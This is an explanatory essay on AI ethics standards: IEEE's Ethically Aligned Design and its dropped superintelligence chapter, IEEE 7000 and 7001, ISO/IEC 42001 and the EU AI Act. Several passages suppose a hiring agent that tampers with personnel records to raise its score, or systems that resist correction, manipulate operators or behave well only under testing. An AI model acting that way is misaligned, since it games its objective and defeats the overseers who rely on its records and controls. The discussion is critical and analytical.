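*Ethically Aligned Design* contains principles, issues and recommendations. It is not one of IEEE's more than 1,900 technical standards in force, which set out requirements or procedures that a team can claim to have followed. Its contributors wrote it outside IEEE's formal procedure for standards but expected parts of it to enter that procedure later. The governors of the IEEE Standards Association endorsed the final edition and offered it to governments and businesses, but it carries a notice that its views are not necessarily IEEE policy.

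Volunteers wrote *Ethically Aligned Design*, but IEEE's counts of them vary. The first draft credits more than a hundred people, the governors' resolution more than a thousand, and *The Benefits of a Multidisciplinary Lens for Artificial Intelligence Systems Ethics*, a later IEEE booklet for teachers, more than 700. The counts may differ because some include people who only sent in comments. The December 2016 draft received over 200 pages of comments, and the December 2017 draft received over 300.

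### Eight principles

The 2016 draft centred on four general concerns: human rights, responsibility, transparency, and education about misuse. By 2019 these had grown into eight principles for people who make and run what IEEE calls "autonomous and intelligent systems". Its contributors preferred this term because they found "AI" too vague.

1. Human rights: respect, promote and protect internationally recognised rights.
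2. Well-being: treat an increase in human well-being as a primary measure of success.
3. Data agency: let people see their data, share it securely and keep control of their identity.
4. Effectiveness: provide evidence that the system works and suits its purpose.
5. Transparency: make sure people can always discover the basis of a particular decision.
6. Accountability: give an unambiguous rationale for every decision.
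7. Awareness of misuse: guard against all potential misuses and risks.
8. Competence: specify the knowledge and skill that safe operation needs, and make sure operators have it.

Ethically Aligned Design covers rights, data and accountability, which are familiar subjects at FAccT, as well as effectiveness, misuse and competence, which would be just as familiar to a safety engineer. Under human rights, it also says that AI systems should always remain subordinate to human judgement and control.

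Some of the recommendations could serve more than one community. Under accountability, for example, IEEE wants makers and operators to register a system's intended use, training data, optimisation goals and reward functions, so that people can always find out who is legally responsible for it. If the maker of the hiring agent in the first section had to register the score it was trained on, a safety researcher could see from the entry what was likely to go wrong.

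The wording of the principles is less helpful. No company can guard against *all* potential misuses, and an engineer can't tell from the principles which ones to leave unaddressed. It is also unclear what to do when two principles conflict, for example when an accident investigator wants detailed logs and the people recorded in them want their data deleted.

### The chapter on superintelligence

The first draft of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) had a chapter on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, but the final edition does not include it. AGI means a system that can do tasks in many areas at least as well as a person, and superintelligence would go well beyond that.

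Six people sat on the committee responsible for it. The co-chairs were Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the 2023 pause letter. The other members were Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley; Carrick Flynn of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre at Oxford; and the computer scientists Bart Selman and Roman Yampolskiy. At least four of the six therefore came from the AI safety community in the narrow sense.

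*Ethically Aligned Design* argued that a badly specified objective becomes more dangerous as a system grows more capable, and Bowman made a similar argument six years later.

The committee thought safety would be hard to add later, and illustrated this with the programming language C. Its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. That saved memory and produced elegant code, but it left programs open to "buffer overflow" attacks, in which an attacker writes past the end of the space set aside for data. Decades later, buffer overflows were still among the most common and damaging software vulnerabilities.

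Much of the advice was technical. The committee wanted research teams to do the following:

- work on known safety problems, and put more effort into them as capabilities grow
- build tools that let operators understand a system's reasoning
- create secure environments for testing systems that might be unsafe
- make systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile or unfamiliar inputs
- keep systems "corrigible", so that they accept shutdown and modification and do not resist their operators

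It also recommended making systems "safe by design", meaning that the other precautions would prove unnecessary if everything went to plan. A system does not qualify if it has strong incentives to manipulate its operators and fails to do so only because someone has restricted its actions. On the committee's view, denying the hiring agent write access to the personnel database is a sensible fail-safe, but the agent would not be safe by design because it would still have an incentive to tamper.

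The committee also proposed a review board, a remedy that IBM and others later adopted under the name of ethics. The committee wanted impartial experts from varied fields to follow a project from the beginning. It also wanted the organisation to decide in advance which events would trigger a special review, such as a system greatly exceeding expectations, improving itself rapidly or resisting correction. These triggers depend on what the system turns out to be able to do, whereas IBM reviews proposed uses. Seven years later, Schuett and colleagues were still working out how such a board might operate.

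The 2016 membership lists show how much the communities mixed. Francesca Rossi, who later co-chaired IBM's board, co-chaired the IEEE committee on building values into machines and was also a scientific adviser to the Future of Life Institute. Her committee included Bourgon, Stephen Cave and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was on the committee for general principles. Three years later, he and Cave wrote about the gap between the two communities. Rossi's committee treated bias against particular groups and the "value alignment" of machines as parts of one problem.

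The AGI chapter shows less mixing of the communities. Judging by their affiliations, none of its six members worked mainly on fairness or human rights, and they cite almost only safety writers such as Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Christiano. A reader interested in bias could have skipped the chapter and still followed the others.

The 2017 draft kept the chapter on AGI and superintelligence, but the 2019 edition dropped it, along with chapters on autonomous weapons and extended reality. IEEE attributed this to "timing reasons" and said the chapters might still appear after passing review. That may be the whole explanation, but it is a little odd that the AGI and weapons chapters, which dated from 2016, were left out while chapters on well-being, affective computing, classical ethics and policy, all added later, were included. IEEE's reviewers also considered how mature each chapter was, whether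 it agreed with IEEE policy, and whether IEEE needed to stay neutral in areas where it might become active. Any of these criteria could have counted against a chapter on superintelligence or weapons, but IEEE does not connect them with the omission.

The word "safety" has since become prominent at IEEE, with a different meaning. IEEE has restarted the project as its Global Initiative 2.0, which promotes a "Safety First Principle", "Safety by Design" and a community of "AI Safety Champions". The programme pays particular attention to generative models and disinformation and does not mention AGI. IEEE also complains that people often misunderstand "safety" by applying the idea from reliability engineering to systems that involve society as well as machines.

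### Do principles change what engineers do?

IEEE's stated mission was to ensure that everyone who designs AI systems is "educated, trained, and empowered to prioritize ethical considerations". This assumes that engineers who know the principles will make different decisions.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested a version of that assumption in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* ACM is the Association for Computing Machinery, another large professional body. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to respond to 11 short scenarios on matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. They told some participants to consider the code when deciding and gave a control group no such instruction. The instruction had no observed effect on the answers.

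The experiment has obvious limits. The decisions were hypothetical, and reading a code once is a weak form of ethical training. With 168 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. The result may not carry over to *Ethically Aligned Design*, which is almost 300 pages long and which an engineer is more likely to meet through a course or a company policy than to consult before a decision. But the result is evidence against the easiest remedy, which is to give people a list of principles and do nothing more.

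Hagendorff (2020) drew on that experiment in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, a review of 22 sets of guidelines that included IEEE's. Accountability, privacy and fairness appeared in about four-fifths of them. Hagendorff suspected that these ideas were popular partly because engineers can turn them into technical problems. The guidelines offered much less on matters such as the environmental and social harms of AI. He also noted that ethics has no mechanism for enforcing ethical norms. A company that ignores a guideline may damage its reputation but usually faces no other consequence.

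In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) explained the difficulty by comparing AI with medicine. Many AI guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics, which seem to influence doctors. But doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and owe the patient a duty of care, whereas a developer works for a company whose interests may differ from those of the people its product affects. Medicine also has a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and courts and licensing bodies that can punish misconduct. Mittelstadt argued that AI development lacks all of these. He added that agreement on a word like "fairness" can hide deep disagreement about what it requires, as it did in the dispute over COMPAS.

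A professional body can write down methods and check whether people have used them. IEEE had started on both before Mittelstadt's article appeared, through its standards and a certification programme. Such a body can't give developers an equivalent of the doctor's patient, whose interests come first, and it can't quickly give them a professional history.

### From a principle to a standard

By 2019 IEEE had fourteen standards projects under way, numbered P7000 to P7013 (the P stands for "project"). Their subjects included algorithmic bias, employers' use of data, automated analysis of faces, and fail-safe design for autonomous machines. IEEE contrasted the series with its traditional standards, which help products work together, function properly and be traded internationally.

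Transparency is the easiest idea to trace from principle to standard. IEEE calls a system transparent if people can discover how and why it made a particular decision. Ethically Aligned Design notes that different people need this for different reasons. Users want to know what the machine is doing, certifiers need to examine its processes and input data, investigators have to reconstruct accidents, courts need evidence, and the public wants grounds for confidence. A single explanation is unlikely to suit all of them.

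*Ethically Aligned Design* recommended new standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency". For example, a care robot could have a "why-did-you-do-that" button that makes it explain its last action. Certifiers could receive a system's algorithms and a record of how they were verified. For investigators, the machine could securely store its sensor readings and internal states, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

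IEEE approved the resulting standard, IEEE 7001, in 2021. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield et al., 2021) describes its design. The standard has a scale for each group of people, from 0, for no transparency, to 5. On the users' scale, a system reaches level 1 if its maker supplies basic information about how it works. The button appears at level 3, and at level 4 a user can also ask what the system would do in another situation. Alan Winfield, who led the work, had co-chaired the committee that wrote the general principles. IEEE had already approved the transparency project by December 2016, so the principle and the standard developed during the same period.

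The transparency principle in Ethically Aligned Design is that people should always be able to discover the basis of a decision. The transparency standard that followed instead defines levels of transparency, and designers choose a level for each group. This requirement is weaker, but an outsider can check whether a system meets it, and a buyer can write "level 3 for users" into a contract. Designers, customers and regulators must still decide how transparent a care robot ought to be.

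### What a team does under IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000 is the most general standard in the series, because it covers the whole design process. IEEE authorised work on it in June 2016 and published it in September 2021 (IEEE, 2021). ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, then adopted the text through a fast-track procedure as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022).

The standard describes how a team can derive technical requirements from people's values and record how each step led to the next.

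The team would begin by describing how the agent will operate and whom it will affect, including applicants, recruiters and the employer paying for it. It would then ask some of those people what matters to them. The questions draw on more than one ethical tradition, covering the system's consequences, its effects on people's character, and the duties it might breach. Suppose applicants object to being rejected without a reason, and to spending an hour talking to a machine that cannot change its decision. The team might record fairness and respect as values and rank them alongside the employer's wish for speed.

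Next, the team would turn each value into a requirement. For fairness, it might require that any rejected applicant can get a reason and have a person review the decision within five days. It would then look for whatever could prevent this, such as an agent that gives plausible reasons unrelated to its actual choice, and design controls in proportion to the risk. An auditor should later be able to trace the reason for storing a certain log back to the applicants' complaint.

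IEEE 7000 goes well beyond a list of principles, and it makes it harder for a company to claim that nobody raised a problem. But according to ISO/IEC/IEEE, it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy. A team could follow the standard and still have to decide for itself whether the résumé screener in the first section was fair.

The process also depends on who takes part. Applicants can explain what a rejection feels like, but they are no more likely than IBM's reviewers to consider that the agent might tamper with personnel records. Reading the AGI committee's warnings would have helped at that point.

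Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) describe the method behind the standard in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*. They also acknowledge that it is hard to measure how ethical a system is, and hard to take responsibility for "hardly controllable ecosystems of interconnected services". The second difficulty has become more pressing. For example, an employer that builds its hiring agent on another company's language model can trace its own choices back to values, but it has no record that lets it do the same for the model.

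Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*, report that the approach has gone through various case studies. Both belonged to the group that wrote the standard, and Spiekermann was its vice-chair, so they know the method well but are not neutral. Use of the standard is voluntary, following it does not amount to complying with the law, and IEEE does not independently verify the contents of its standards.

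### CertifAIEd and Vienna

IEEE's first draft, published in 2016, went further than voluntary standards. It called for an independent, internationally coordinated body to monitor whether products met ethical criteria, both at launch and as they changed afterwards. It cited the legal scholar Andrew Tutt's proposal for an "FDA for algorithms", a regulator modelled on the American agency that approves medicines, with the power to keep products off the market.

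IEEE created a voluntary certification programme for companies and public bodies. In 2019 the aim was to develop marks for transparency, accountability and the reduction of algorithmic bias. The programme, now called CertifAIEd, has since added privacy. An organisation submits a particular system, and a trained assessor checks evidence about it against the relevant criteria. If the system meets them, the organisation can display the mark.

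The IEEE Standards Association presents Vienna as its success story, the first city in the world to earn the certification for an AI system. The certification covers only that system, not the city's other uses of AI. In its account, the association does not identify the system, explain what the assessors examined, or say whether the city had to change anything to pass. Whether the city made changes would be the most useful detail, because a certificate that only confirms existing good practice does not show that certification improves conduct.

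The certification programme's independence is also in question, because IEEE writes the criteria, runs the programme and promotes it. Ali Hessami, who chaired the working group for IEEE 7000, was vice-chair of the programme in 2019. This overlap helps keep the standard and the programme consistent, but the arrangement is quite different from the separate overseer described in the 2016 draft. In Mittelstadt's terms, IEEE has supplied methods and a mild form of accountability. An organisation that fails an assessment, or never applies for one, can keep using its system unless a law or contract prevents it.

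### Who uses them

The European Commission's expert group on AI named *Ethically Aligned Design* as a major source of inspiration for its draft ethics guidelines. IEEE reports that the document also guided work at the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and cites IBM's *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook for designers, as an example of its influence on industry.

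Evidence that it has changed products is much thinner. In an article from 2024 or later, the IEEE Standards Association still used Vienna as its only example and gave no figure for the number of systems certified. IEEE offers the text of IEEE 7000 free, so price is not the obstacle. Yet one of the four aims of IEEE's Global Initiative 2.0 is an awareness campaign to "revitalise" the 7000 series, which suggests that fewer engineers use the standards than IEEE had hoped. Companies that want a certificate can also choose ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI as a whole.

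Counting certificates would only partly show whether the process works. A better test would resemble the experiment by McNamara and colleagues, but with real projects. Some teams would follow IEEE 7000 and others would work as usual, then outside reviewers would look for harms in the finished systems without knowing which teams had used the standard. This would cost far more than a study using 11 scenarios, and a null result would be awkward for IEEE, but it would show whether a process can change what developers do when a code of ethics apparently could not.

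## ISO/IEC standards and the rules for writing them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have adopted IEEE 7000 as an international standard and also write their own AI standards. Under one of these, ISO/IEC 42001, companies can earn a certificate for the way they manage AI.

The ISO/IEC Directives, which are easily confused with these standards, are rules for the people who write standards. They cover matters such as who may propose a standard, how long a ballot lasts and how many votes a draft needs. They apply equally to standards on screw threads and on AI. They contain no requirements for AI systems, so it would be meaningless to advertise a chatbot as "compliant with the ISO/IEC Directives".

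ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the two bodies' joint committee on information technology, publishes the AI requirements and guidance in separate documents. It dates from 2017, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating countries and six published standards. By June 2026, it credited the subcommittee with at least 59 standards.

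These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract relies on them. But under World Trade Organization rules, governments are supposed to base technical regulations on international standards where they can. The people who write the standards can therefore affect companies in countries that took little part in drafting them.

### From proposal to publication

Part 1 of the Directives covers procedure. Part 2 covers the structure and wording of documents, including the convention that "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

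ISO/IEC (2026) published the current Part 1 in July, and it took effect on 5 October. Marco Rossi's *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (2026), a letter to ISO's members, summarises the changes. ISO and IEC share a single set of procedures for the first time, and a new "adoption process" replaces the fast track through which they adopted IEEE 7000.

Each country has one vote, cast by its national standards body. A country that joins a committee as a participating member has to vote on the committee's drafts. Other countries can ignore the early stages and still vote on the last two drafts.

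| Stage | What happens | Who decides | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A ballot of 8 to 12 weeks on whether to start | Participating members | Two-thirds of those voting, plus experts from at least five of the countries in favour (four in a small committee) |
| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | The working group | Consensus |
| Committee | Countries comment for 8 to 16 weeks | The committee's chair | Consensus, as the chair judges it |
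| Enquiry | A 12-week vote | All national bodies | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | A 6-week vote on the final draft, unless the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes | All national bodies | The same as for enquiry |
| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish | Their central offices | No vote |

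If the European Trade Union Confederation wanted a standard on hiring agents like the one in the first section, it could propose one, because its type of liaison with SC 42 lets outside organisations suggest work and appoint experts. But it has no vote, so it would need to persuade enough countries to vote for the proposal. Each country decides its position domestically. In India, a committee called LITD 30 does this for SC 42's drafts, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards.

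If the proposal passed, experts would start writing. The experts whom countries and the confederation appoint act in a personal capacity, so they don't formally represent anybody.

The committee stage depends heavily on the chair, who decides when countries have reached consensus. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide case by case which interests count as "concerned". If the unions' experts objected throughout to a clause that let the agent reject people without human review, the leaders might treat this as sustained opposition and would then have to try in good faith to resolve it. If they couldn't, they could still go ahead, because sustained opposition is not a veto, but the objectors could appeal.

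An enquiry draft must meet both voting thresholds, so it can fail even when more than two-thirds of participating members support it. Suppose 30 participating members vote, 21 in favour and 9 against. The draft has 70% support, but if nobody else votes, it fails because 30% of the votes are negative, which is above the one-quarter limit. If ten other countries also vote in favour, the negative share falls to 9 out of 40, or 22.5%, and the draft passes. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments aren't counted.

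A project now has 36 months to reach the approval stage, with one possible extension of up to a year. After that, ISO or IEC cancels it automatically. According to AI Standards Hub's *Information Technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), 42001 entered its pre-draft stage in August 2020 and its draft stage on 9 November 2022, and was published on 18 December 2023. The process took nearly 40 months. OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after the draft stage began, so drafters probably wrote much of the text before most companies had used a general-purpose chatbot.

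### The four main documents

**ISO/IEC 42001** covers how an organisation manages AI but sets no limits on what a model may do. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Senior managers have to approve an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation then has to assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, check whether the treatment works and correct what goes wrong. The standard has the same structure as ISO's standards for managing quality and information security, so a company that already follows one of those can extend its procedures.

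An annex lists 38 controls, or measures for managing risk. They include keeping logs while a system is in use, recording where data came from, and giving people outside the organisation a way to report harm. An organisation can leave out a control if it gives a reason.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk broadly as the "effect of uncertainty", which includes good outcomes as well as bad ones. Safety engineers usually define risk as the chance and severity of harm, and a company may use that definition if it suits its industry.

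The first edition, ISO/IEC (2023), was still current in July 2026. Europe's standards bodies have adopted it, and the Slovenian version, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), appeared in May. The standard is separate from those written to support the EU AI Act.

**ISO/IEC 23894**, from 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risks. For example, a company following 42001 must decide which risks it will accept, and can use 23894 to help it decide. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2026), describes guidance that any organisation can adapt to its circumstances.

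**ISO/IEC 42005**, on impact assessment, is the newest of the four. Its first and current edition came out in May 2025. A risk assessment under 42001 starts from the organisation's objectives for AI, while an impact assessment starts from the people and societies a system may affect. For the hiring agent, those people would include applicants who have no contract with the company that made it. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) recommends repeating the assessment from design through to use. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), the British edition, includes a classification of harms and benefits and a template.

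**ISO/IEC TR 24368**, a Technical Report (TR) published in 2022, deals with ethics most directly. Its full title is *Information technology -- Artificial intelligence -- Overview of ethical and societal concerns*, and it was still current in August 2026. ISO describes it as a high-level overview of concerns such as bias, privacy and loss of autonomy, and adds that it does not promote any specific value system.

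Under the Directives, a Technical Report can't contain requirements, recommendations or permissions, and it needs only a simple majority of the participating members who vote. The document about ethics is therefore the easiest of the four to approve, and the only one that gives a company nothing to follow. A reasonable explanation is that countries with very different values would struggle to agree on ethical rules for AI. They can more easily agree that a company should find out whom its system affects, which is how 42001 and 42005 bring in ethical concerns.

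In the first section's terms, 42001 is mostly governance, because it deals with responsibilities, records and audits. Its impact assessments also cover subjects from AI ethics. SC 42 exchanges documents with ISO's committee on the safety of machinery, a field with long experience of preventing accidents. Committees on nuclear power controls and railways can read SC 42's documents. The British catalogue files the ethics report under both "Safety" and "Human rights".

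AI safety as Bowman describes it hardly appears. None of the 38 controls deals specifically with a system that pursues the wrong goal or behaves well only during tests. SC 42 has liaisons with 29 outside organisations, including Consumers International, UNESCO and the Partnership on AI, but none is devoted to alignment or existential risk. Safety researchers could still take part through their national standards bodies.

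### A company applies for a 42001 certificate

Suppose the company that makes the hiring agent wants a certificate because its customers keep asking for one. It first decides what its management system will cover. If it included the agent but left out an older product, a buyer could not use the certificate to judge that product.

Next, the company sets its risk criteria. Suppose a test shows that the agent, like the résumé screener in the first section, selects 30% of men and 15% of women, so the women's rate is half the men's. If the company requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one, a rule of thumb that American regulators use, the agent fails and the company has to act. The same agent would pass if the company required only 40%. 42001 does not specify a threshold, though discrimination law might rule out one as low as 40%.

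The company also assesses the agent's impact on applicants, including foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using it to screen out older workers. It then writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it needs and gives reasons for including or excluding each one. A manager approves the plan for treating the risks and accepts any remaining risk. Before outside auditors arrive, the company must carry out an internal audit and senior managers must review the results.

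The outside auditor needs some knowledge of AI, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for auditors' competence. The auditor might trace the gap between men and women through the records to see whether the risk assessment included it, which control the company chose, who was responsible for that control and whether anyone checked that it worked. If the company promised to test for bias every three months but did so only twice in a year, the auditor would record a nonconformity. The company would then have to find the cause, correct it and look for similar failures.

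The auditor may read the results of tests on the agent, but 42001 doesn't require the auditor to run any. The company chose the tests and the pass marks, so the certificate can't show that the agent treats applicants fairly by any measure other than the company's own.

It also can't rule out the possibility that worries the safety researcher, that the agent would change leaving dates in the personnel database to improve its score. If nobody at the company thought of this, it would be missing from the risk assessment, the controls and the tests, and the paperwork could still be in order. A good auditor might raise the possibility, but would have no standard test for it. Even if the company did choose a control, 42001 warns that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

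The certificate also gives limited assurance about the language model underneath the agent. The company needs a process for checking that its suppliers' products fit its approach to responsible AI, but it might do this by reading documents from the model's developer. If the developer releases a significantly changed version, the company should reassess the risks, but the certificate does not show that the new version behaves like the old one.

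Still, a certified company should be better prepared if the agent tampers with the database. It should have logs of what the agent did, a way for employees to report concerns, and somebody whose job is to respond. The certificate is decent evidence that a company is organised to find and deal with problems, but weak evidence of how often its agent causes them.

### Kennedy's argument about industry

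Because 42001 leaves so much to the company, it matters how much companies influenced its drafting. In *Social worlds analysis of AI ethics* (undated, but citing events from 2021), Kennedy argues that industry decides what AI ethics covers and that official standard-setting helps it do so.

In sociology, a "social world" is a loose group of people and organisations who share interests, conventions and language. Kennedy treats AI ethics as one such world, with industry, government and academia as its main subgroups. These subgroups are based on where people work, while the labels ethics, governance and safety distinguish people mainly by the harms they worry about.

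According to Kennedy, companies present AI ethics as a form of corporate social responsibility, which is voluntary and good for profits. Governments have less data and technical ability than the companies, so they invite companies to help write standards and often defer to them. Academics criticise the companies, but many depend on them for money, data and computing power. Much academic work is therefore about technical ways to reduce bias, which companies can adopt without changing their business. On this view, a standard may lead a company to check its hiring agent for bias, but not to ask whether employers should use such agents at all.

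Kennedy's evidence on standards comes from the United States, where the National Institute of Standards and Technology works with technology companies on its AI standards and a former chief executive of Google led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. For academia, Kennedy cites a research programme on fairness that the National Science Foundation ran with Amazon. Kennedy also cites Hagendorff's conclusion that ethics guidelines mostly fail to change what developers do.

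These examples show that companies had access to the people making decisions, but Kennedy gives no case of a company getting a particular clause into a standard or keeping one out. The commission advised the government and did not write standards, and none of the examples concerns ISO or IEC.

SC 42's work does fit the argument in some ways. *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* examines an AI project under the joint committee and considers how ethical guidelines could build on ISO's existing standard on social responsibility. This is close to the framework that Kennedy says companies prefer. 42001 also suits companies by letting them set their own risk criteria, though a standard for organisations of every size and type could hardly set one figure for all.

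The obvious reply to Kennedy is that the Directives limit what any one party can do. Companies have no votes. The United States has one vote, like every other member country, and its secretariat must set aside national interests. Blocking a draft takes more than a quarter of the votes cast. Trade unions, consumer groups and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law can appoint people to help with the drafting.

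This is a good answer to the claim that one company or country controls SC 42, but Kennedy's claim is about industry as a whole. Companies in different countries often want the same things, and one vote per country does little to balance their influence if their employees are prominent on the national committees too. Under the Directives, national bodies must take account of all relevant interests at home, but can decide how. A committee may also limit how many experts each country appoints to a working group, but a multinational company could still have employees in several delegations.

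The timing of the votes also favours people who can afford to attend meetings for three years. Experts settle much of the text before all the national bodies can vote on it. A country can't make its vote in favour conditional on a change to a clause, and nobody can make technical changes to the final draft.

An outsider would find it hard to check who employed the experts who drafted ISO/IEC 42001, or which of their proposals ended up in the standard, because SC 42's working documents are open only to people with an account.

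## Governance researchers, regulators and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act is binding, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. People from AI ethics, AI safety and industry tried to influence its text. The governance community consists of the people who draft, apply and study such laws, and they came to the subject by two routes.

### Two kinds of governance specialist

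Some governance specialists come from law, public policy and corporate compliance. They include civil servants, product safety regulators, auditors and data protection lawyers. Many moved to AI from privacy, like the chief privacy officer who co-chaired IBM's ethics board. The International Association of Privacy Professionals began certifying "AI governance professionals" in 2024. These specialists usually start from existing duties, such as not discriminating in hiring, and work out how an organisation can meet them when it uses AI.

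Others came from AI safety. Their best-known institution, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), began inside Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, GovAI's first director traced it to the institute's long-standing work on superintelligence. Its funders have included the Leverhulme Trust, the Future of Life Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism (GovAI, 2018).

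*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set out a research agenda for the new field. Its central problem was to devise "global norms, policies, and institutions" that would make the development and use of advanced AI beneficial. Dafoe used "advanced" to mean systems much more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. The agenda covered what is technically possible, how companies, governments and the public are likely to behave, and what arrangements would be ideal.

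To show what governance had to prepare for, Dafoe imagined a laboratory that expects a major effort to give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, possibly in persuasion, cyber-operations or AI research. The laboratory doesn't know which ability will come first, or how hard it will be to build such a system safely. Someone would need to have worked out beforehand what to advise the laboratory and its government, and how to stop rival companies and countries from racing each other.

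Dafoe described four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- lasting totalitarian rule, with the help of surveillance and lie detection
- war between great powers, possibly nuclear
- superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values
- competition so intense that people give up what they value in order to keep up

Only the mismatch of goals is an alignment problem. The other three could happen even if every system did exactly what its operator wanted. Dafoe thought the right institutions were plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with all four. He concentrated on extreme risks partly because markets often fail to deal with them, and partly because his intended readers, including many effective altruists, already prioritized them. He did not claim that these risks were the most likely or the most important.

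Some people in AI safety see governance as part of their own community's work, alongside strategy, technical research and recruitment. On this view, a technical researcher might look for methods to make a model's reasoning readable, while a governance researcher looks for a policy that would get companies to use those methods. Dafoe's agenda fits this view fairly well, since it pairs governance with safety and its acknowledgements include Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

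Others in the same circles object that "governance" then covers two groups with opposed priorities. People who worry about discrimination want rules for the narrow systems that employers and police forces already use. Someone whose main fear is superintelligence might support those rules only because they would slow AI development. The critics find this tactic strange and think it could cause a backlash. The usual reply is that both groups want AI to be safe and beneficial and have plenty of common ground.

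If a community is a group of people who share funders, venues and co-authors, the objection seems right for 2018. A compliance officer at a bank and a researcher at GovAI would have had few colleagues in common then. They have more to do with each other now because the AI Act contains rules that matter to both.

### From ethics guidelines to risk tiers

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. They included Jaan Tallinn and IBM's Francesca Rossi, who had worked together on IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019.

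The guidelines had seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Most of these are familiar from AI ethics. Under "safety", the group covered topics such as hacking, accuracy and fallback plans. It gave longer-term concerns one short paragraph and mentioned superintelligence in a footnote, where it added that many people thought such ideas unrealistic.

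Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, worked with Urs Bergmann of the retailer Zalando on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The list included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. Metzinger wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that industry members insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The published guidelines discuss "critical concerns" instead. This is one disappointed member's account, but it explains why the guidelines prohibited nothing despite their many requirements.

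The Commission revived some of the red lines when it proposed a law in April 2021. It wanted to ban social scoring by public authorities but left military AI out of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts that the proposal sorted AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes the resulting levels.

| Level of risk | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database; emotion recognition at work | Ban |
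| High | Software that sorts CVs, marks exams or scores credit; AI in robot-assisted surgery | Allowed if the provider meets detailed requirements |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Duty to disclose that AI is involved |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No new duties |

Lawyers and regulators strongly influenced the high-risk tier. The Commission modelled it on European product safety law, under which the maker of a toy or a lift checks the product against legal requirements, documents the result and attaches a CE mark.

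The résumé screener in the first section would be high-risk under the Act. Its maker would have to manage risks throughout the system's life, examine the training data for bias, keep logs, give employers clear instructions and make it possible for a person to oversee the system. These duties combine concerns from ethics, governance and safety. However, the maker of a hiring system can assess its own compliance, without an outside inspector.

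Rights groups thought the proposal did too little for people subjected to AI. In November 2021, EDRi and more than 100 other organisations asked for wider bans, compulsory assessments of effects on fundamental rights, and ways for people to complain. The Act partly met each demand. It bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but not at borders. Police may not use profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. The groups wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public, but the Act lets police use it for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person.

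Public bodies and some companies, such as banks that score credit, will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Ordinary private employers will not have to, but the high-risk rules will let a rejected applicant ask the employer to explain the screener's role in the decision.

### IBM, OpenAI and the Senate hearing

The 2021 tiers work best for systems with a definite purpose, which a general-purpose chatbot lacks. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, lawmakers had to decide whether to regulate the underlying models as well as their uses. Witnesses at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023 gave them conflicting advice.

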